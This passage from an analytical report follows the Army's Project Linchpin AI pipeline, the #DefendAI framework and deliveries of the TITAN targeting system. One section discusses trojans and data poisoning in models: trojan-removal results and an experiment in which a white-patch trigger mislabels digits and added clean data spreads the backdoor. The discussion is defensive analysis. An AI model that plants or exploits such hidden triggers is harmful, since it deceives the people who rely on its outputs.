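Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a Senate bill from October 2026 would require contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon about any sabotage of their data or models, and about who has access to them. This threshold would leave out many of the small companies that Linchpin hoped to attract.

The Pentagon issued templates for documentation from AI vendors that same month. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the templates implement the Trump administration's rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in large language models. They do not address the history of a model that detects launchers in radar images.

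### Safeguards matched to the stakes

After dropping the AI-BOM, the Army turned to building its own ability to test models. In May 2024 Bang and Swanson presented the AI Layered Defense Framework, or #DefendAI, which was meant to focus effort where a failure would do the most harm.

Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* described the first version as an upside-down pyramid. Weapons and tactical systems were at the top because an error there could kill people, and they would get protections designed for each use. Business systems such as accounting would share reusable protections. Isolated or internal systems might need only the light safeguards already built into Linchpin's platform. TITAN belongs at the top, so its models would have needed more protection than the platform supplied by default.

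The details were still undecided. Bang and Swanson asked companies for advice and planned formal requests for information that summer. The Army also ran prize contests for small businesses. *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* (Volkwine, 2024) describes one that offered up to $370,000 in prizes and $8 million in follow-on contracts for defenses against attacks on AI.

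By December the framework had three layers, with state-of-the-art defenses for models that the Army could not allow to be compromised. Swanson (2024), in *The Calculus of Caution*, compared this to putting a better lock on a bank vault than on a piggy bank. The Army was still building the framework, which would give program managers a toolkit to assess their own risks. Letting managers do this is a weakness, because one who is behind schedule has a reason to choose a layer with weaker defenses.

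Swanson's article appears to be the last detailed public account of #DefendAI. In September 2025 the Army launched a newer effort, Project ARIA. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* lists ARIA's three aims as a "model armory" to deliver AI to frontline units, tools to automate budgeting, and AI for managing supplies. None of these is a system for matching safeguards to risk. It is unclear whether the Army finished #DefendAI, absorbed it into something else or let it lapse.

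### Does retraining in a controlled environment help?

The Army's other answer was to control the place where it trains models. Bang told reporters in April 2024 that it was easier to keep out poisoned data and trojans "in a controlled, trusted environment that DoD or the Army owns", according to Breaking Defense. That environment would also be a safe place to validate or retrain outside models.

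The claim is sound for a model that the Army trains from scratch on its own data. Fewer people can alter the images or labels, and the Army can record who did. This would make an outside attack harder, but it would not stop a dishonest insider or expose decoys in images from the field.

The controlled environment offers much weaker protection against a trojan that is already in a model when it arrives. Bang expected industry to remain better at developing algorithms and the Army to train them further on military data, so many of Linchpin's models would start outside that environment. Retraining a model that contains a trojan teaches it to recognize launchers, but may leave the hidden behavior in place.

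Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* reports results for six existing cleaning methods, several of which retrain the model on clean images. The methods cut one trojan's success rate from 94% to between 1% and 39%. Another trojan had worked 99.8% of the time, and the best method reduced that to 10%, while the worst had no effect. An Army team would not know in advance which kind of trojan it had.

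Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data during training can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. In one experiment, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. They then tested whether the patch would also fool the network on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned.

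With the poison alone, the network classified 9.8% of those patched digits as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labeled images of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network almost never made this mistake without the patch. The patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 in both cases, so in this experiment the poison created the trojan and the clean data spread it to new digits.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast explains the effect. In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so the network can learn to associate the label 7 with either. Clean images of the same digits without the patch rule out the digits as the cause, so the network learns to rely on the patch. Adding the same number of clean images of the other digits instead lowered the figure to 6.2%.

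The experiments used only this digit reader and two small language models, so the effect may not carry over to models that interpret radar or aerial images. They also mixed clean and poisoned data in the same training run, so they do not show that retraining a trojaned model later on clean data would make the trojan worse. The clearest lesson for Linchpin is that screening a batch of images on its own could miss poisoned data. The Army might train a test model on a suspect batch, see nothing wrong and add the batch to its main collection, where similar clean images could bring out the hidden behavior.

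Retraining a vendor's model also requires the legal right to change it. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it rights to modify and upgrade their AI, and that it published a guide to negotiating for those rights in August 2025. Bills in both chambers of Congress would strengthen its position by presuming that the government has broad rights in whatever a contractor delivers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed that presumption in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) because contractors would have to prove that they deserved tighter control over what they deliver. The intellectual property concerns that ended the AI-BOM could therefore also limit which models the Army can legally retrain.

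## What was delivered between 2023 and 2026

Safeguards and retraining rights are useful only if the Army has models to apply them to. It is hard to tell from the Army's announcements how many models Linchpin supplied, because they tend not to distinguish between four different things.

A plan is what the Army intends to do. A pilot is a trial with a few users, which the Army can drop afterwards. A program of record has approved requirements and a budget line, so it is more likely to continue after its sponsors leave, but it may not have produced anything yet. Only a model in use, which soldiers run on real data as part of their work, helps analysts with tasks such as finding a launcher.

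### How far Linchpin got as a program

Officials described Linchpin to about 1,200 industry and Army attendees in Philadelphia in May 2023 but differed on how much it should attempt. AFCEA reported that Bang hoped the pipeline could eventually serve the whole Army. Kitz, whose office ran Linchpin, wanted to begin with specific problems and data sets. He said the project's ambition "makes me nervous", according to Breaking Defense's *Army charts path ahead for Project Linchpin AI/ML initiative*. He expected to get a lot wrong at first and asked the companies there for help.

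Anderson told the same audience that the Army planned to draft a specification by July, hold an industry day, ask for white papers by October and sign the first of several contracts in March or April 2024. He had to write requirements from scratch because the Army had no standalone requirements documents for AI.

On November 1, 2023, Linchpin entered the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's faster route for buying software. Programs settle their requirements and strategy in this phase, then deliver software in the execution phase. Patel and Anderson aimed to circulate their draft requirements for comment by May 2024.

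Their slides therefore called Linchpin a program of record prematurely. Two later articles, *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy* (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024) and *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (European Security & Defence, 2025), do not mention approved requirements or a move to the execution phase.

### Research contracts and prizes

The first contracts came earlier than Anderson's timetable but were small. In September 2023 the Army hired Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, and Red Hat for a combined $2 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards contracts for first AI program of record* (2023). The Army spent about 90 times as much on TITAN's prototypes. The contracts were to last six months, with an option of up to five years. They covered research into the TORC design principles but not supplying models to units.

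The Army's small-business research program also invested nearly $10 million in five companies working on Linchpin's priorities in fiscal 2024, Volkwine and Lusher report. Their article, published in the first days of fiscal 2025, gives the program's forecast that Linchpin contracts would reach $45 million that year. Both writers did contract work for Booz Allen, which had a stake in Linchpin.

The Army also ran prize contests, mostly for tools to build, test or protect models. Latent AI, the company Chai co-founded, won a Linchpin category in one of them, as did Enveil, which makes privacy software. A later contest, launched in March 2024, offered up to $603,000 in prizes and had 16 finalists. One finalist, R-DEX Systems, proposed software to detect drift. Another, Trail of Bits, had a tool that compiles an AI bill of materials and checks it for weaknesses. The Army had stopped asking vendors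 for that document by then, but such a tool might have let it compile some of the information itself.

A third finalist, Striveworks, entered software for comparing the performance of models. Two years later it won the contract to run NGC2's model registry. Linchpin may have helped bring the company to the Army's attention, though the contest may have had nothing to do with the award.

Linchpin's planned open architecture, with common standards for data and labels, was still a goal in November 2025, according to European Security & Defence.

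In their slides, Patel and Anderson mention active pilot work with operational units but do not name the units or give results. The Central Command pilot delivered a model to a unit, but the model did not work properly there.

### A new name and a new home

In October 2025 Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, who had recently taken over the office behind Linchpin, said the project would probably be renamed "AI and ML tools". Minadeo reported that Chaney did not "see the Army walking away from that capability". The Army also planned to consolidate Linchpin under NGC2, whereas the original goal, according to DefenseScoop (2023), was a standalone program of record.

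Two months later, Heininger identified Anderson, Linchpin's former manager, as project manager for Data and AI in the Army's command, control and network organization. In the same article, Welch promised "a pipeline" that would quickly supply models where the Army had gaps, so the organization planned to do much the same job as Linchpin. But the article does not mention Linchpin, so it does not show that the program's staff or money moved with Anderson.

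TITAN stayed in Anderson's former office, where Col. Jonathan Lipscomb was project manager by September 2026. If Linchpin did move to the network organization, it no longer shared a manager with TITAN, its first customer.

Linchpin's name, office and funding in 2026 remain unclear. HigherGov's *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Adv Dev* lists a fiscal 2026 request of $3.1 million, but that money was for TITAN's early development. An entry for Linchpin in the Army's budget books, under either name, would be much better evidence that the program continued than Chaney's assurance.

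NGC2 had far more money. The Army requested $4 billion for it for fiscal 2027 (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*). In September 2026, III Armored Corps at Fort Hood, Texas, became the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a consolidated rollout (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October, the Army awarded Anduril up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). It then awarded nine companies $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). These sums cover a whole battlefield network, so they can't be used to work out how much the Army spends on supplying models.

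If models reach units through NGC2, their security will depend partly on the security of that network. Welch told Axios that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before the Army allows it onto the network. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Axios does not report what the investigators found.

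These checks suit ordinary software better than models, because a code scan searches a program's instructions for flaws and would miss a trojan in a model. NGC2 therefore needs separate tests for its models, and the validation tools in Striveworks' contract could provide some of them.

Project ARIA's "model armory" is a similar effort under different leadership. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy under secretary, leads ARIA (Song, 2026, *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*). *Harnessing AI for the future* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes an armory from which soldiers would request and receive AI tailored to their needs, ready to run where an enemy is disrupting communications. This resembles Linchpin's deployment stage, but the announcement does not mention Linchpin.

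### TITAN's trucks

The evidence of delivery is much better for TITAN than for Linchpin. In March 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $178.4 million to develop and deliver ten TITAN prototypes, five Advanced and five Basic, according to *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (Nesaw, 2024). Palantir had already built an Advanced prototype for the competition, in which it beat the defense contractor RTX.

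The 1st Multi-Domain Task Force was the first unit to get an Advanced prototype. It arrived in July 2024, and the program office spent the next five months on integration, testing and training before handing it over on December 18, according to Glidewell. That prototype was apparently not one of the ten. In March 2025 Palantir announced the first two deliveries under the new agreement, one of each version, and said they were on time and on budget, Albon reported in Defense News.

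Palantir had delivered all ten TITAN prototypes by September 2026. Barnes told DefenseScoop that five were on medium trucks, three on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle and two on a light infantry vehicle. Palantir said the prototypes were "currently fielded with the operational force", so soldiers had them before the Army ordered production versions.

On September 1, 2026, the Army ordered four Advanced and four Basic TITAN systems for $192 million, due within 18 months. Palantir gets $127 million to lead production, and Anduril gets $65 million to make the vehicle-mounted systems and integrate their power and cooling, according to Giangreco (2026), in *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production*.

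The production systems cost an average of $24 million each, compared with about $17.8 million for the prototypes, even though the prototype award also paid for development. The two awards may divide hardware and support differently, so the averages do not prove that TITAN became more expensive.

Once the new order is delivered, the Army will have 18 systems, including the prototypes. That is less than a fifth of the eventual total, which officials estimated in 2025 at 100 to 150. The Army expects to order more in fiscal 2027.

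### Exercises and independent tests

TITAN took part in the July 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert. Officials told DefenseScoop that TITAN's AI combined images with intercepted signals to locate targets more accurately. Several TITANs across the training area shared data through Lattice, the Anduril software that underlies NGC2, and together covered more targets. Lipscomb said units were able to nominate targets from TITAN and act on them.

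This is good evidence that TITAN can pass targets to a unit over the new network. It is much weaker evidence of how well the models find targets, because the officials gave no figures for accuracy, missed targets or false alarms. When reporters asked what needed improvement, Lipscomb mentioned tactics, procedures and the cultural difficulty of getting the Army to accept the technology, but gave no details.

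An independent test could supply the missing figures. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports each year on whether major systems work in realistic conditions. The contents list of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has 28 entries for Army programs, including one for a version of the truck family that carries TITAN Advanced, but none for TITAN, Linchpin or NGC2. The report covers fiscal 2025, so it could not have included the Mojave exercise.

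Caleb Royster of Palantir, the company that sells TITAN, told Axios that the system had gone through "a tremendous amount of testing", but he gave no results. His claim may be true, and soldiers did use the prototypes for years before the production order.

### Whose models TITAN runs

TITAN's delivery would count as a success for Linchpin only if TITAN runs Linchpin's models. An official told Schere in 2023 that the Army planned for it to do so. The plan had not changed by June 2024, when Inside Defense's *Key Issues SDA non-traditional contractors GAO on NGI Maven AI* listed TITAN as one of the first two uses Linchpin "will support", along with large language models for the Army's intelligence data platform.

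None of these accounts shows a Linchpin model running in TITAN. The reports on the production order were an obvious place to mention one, since by then the Army had ten prototypes and a major exercise to discuss. DefenseScoop explains how TITAN's models filter candidates and recommend targets, but neither it nor Axios names the models' supplier or mentions Linchpin.

Palantir is an obvious candidate for the source of TITAN's models because it leads the system's software work. But it need not have trained them, since Linchpin was meant to let the Army load models from other developers. The geospatial agency's Maven program is another possibility. Patel and Anderson listed it among the organizations helping Linchpin, so a Maven model could have reached TITAN directly or through Linchpin's pipeline.

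An Army research center was another possible source of AI for TITAN. In June 2024 it told Inside Defense that it was seeking "software augmentation capabilities" to run inside the system. TITAN may well run models from several suppliers, since HigherGov mentions Linchpin only as an example of the efforts meant to bring AI to TITAN.

Linchpin probably did not supply AI for the earliest TITAN prototype. Palantir built that prototype for the competition before March 2024, and Linchpin was still drafting its requirements that spring. A pilot could have supplied a model sooner, but the prototype could hardly have depended on a pipeline that was still being planned. Linchpin had more time to contribute to the ten later prototypes, the last of which arrived in 2026. By then Anderson had left for the network organization, and the Army had announced that Linchpin would move there too.
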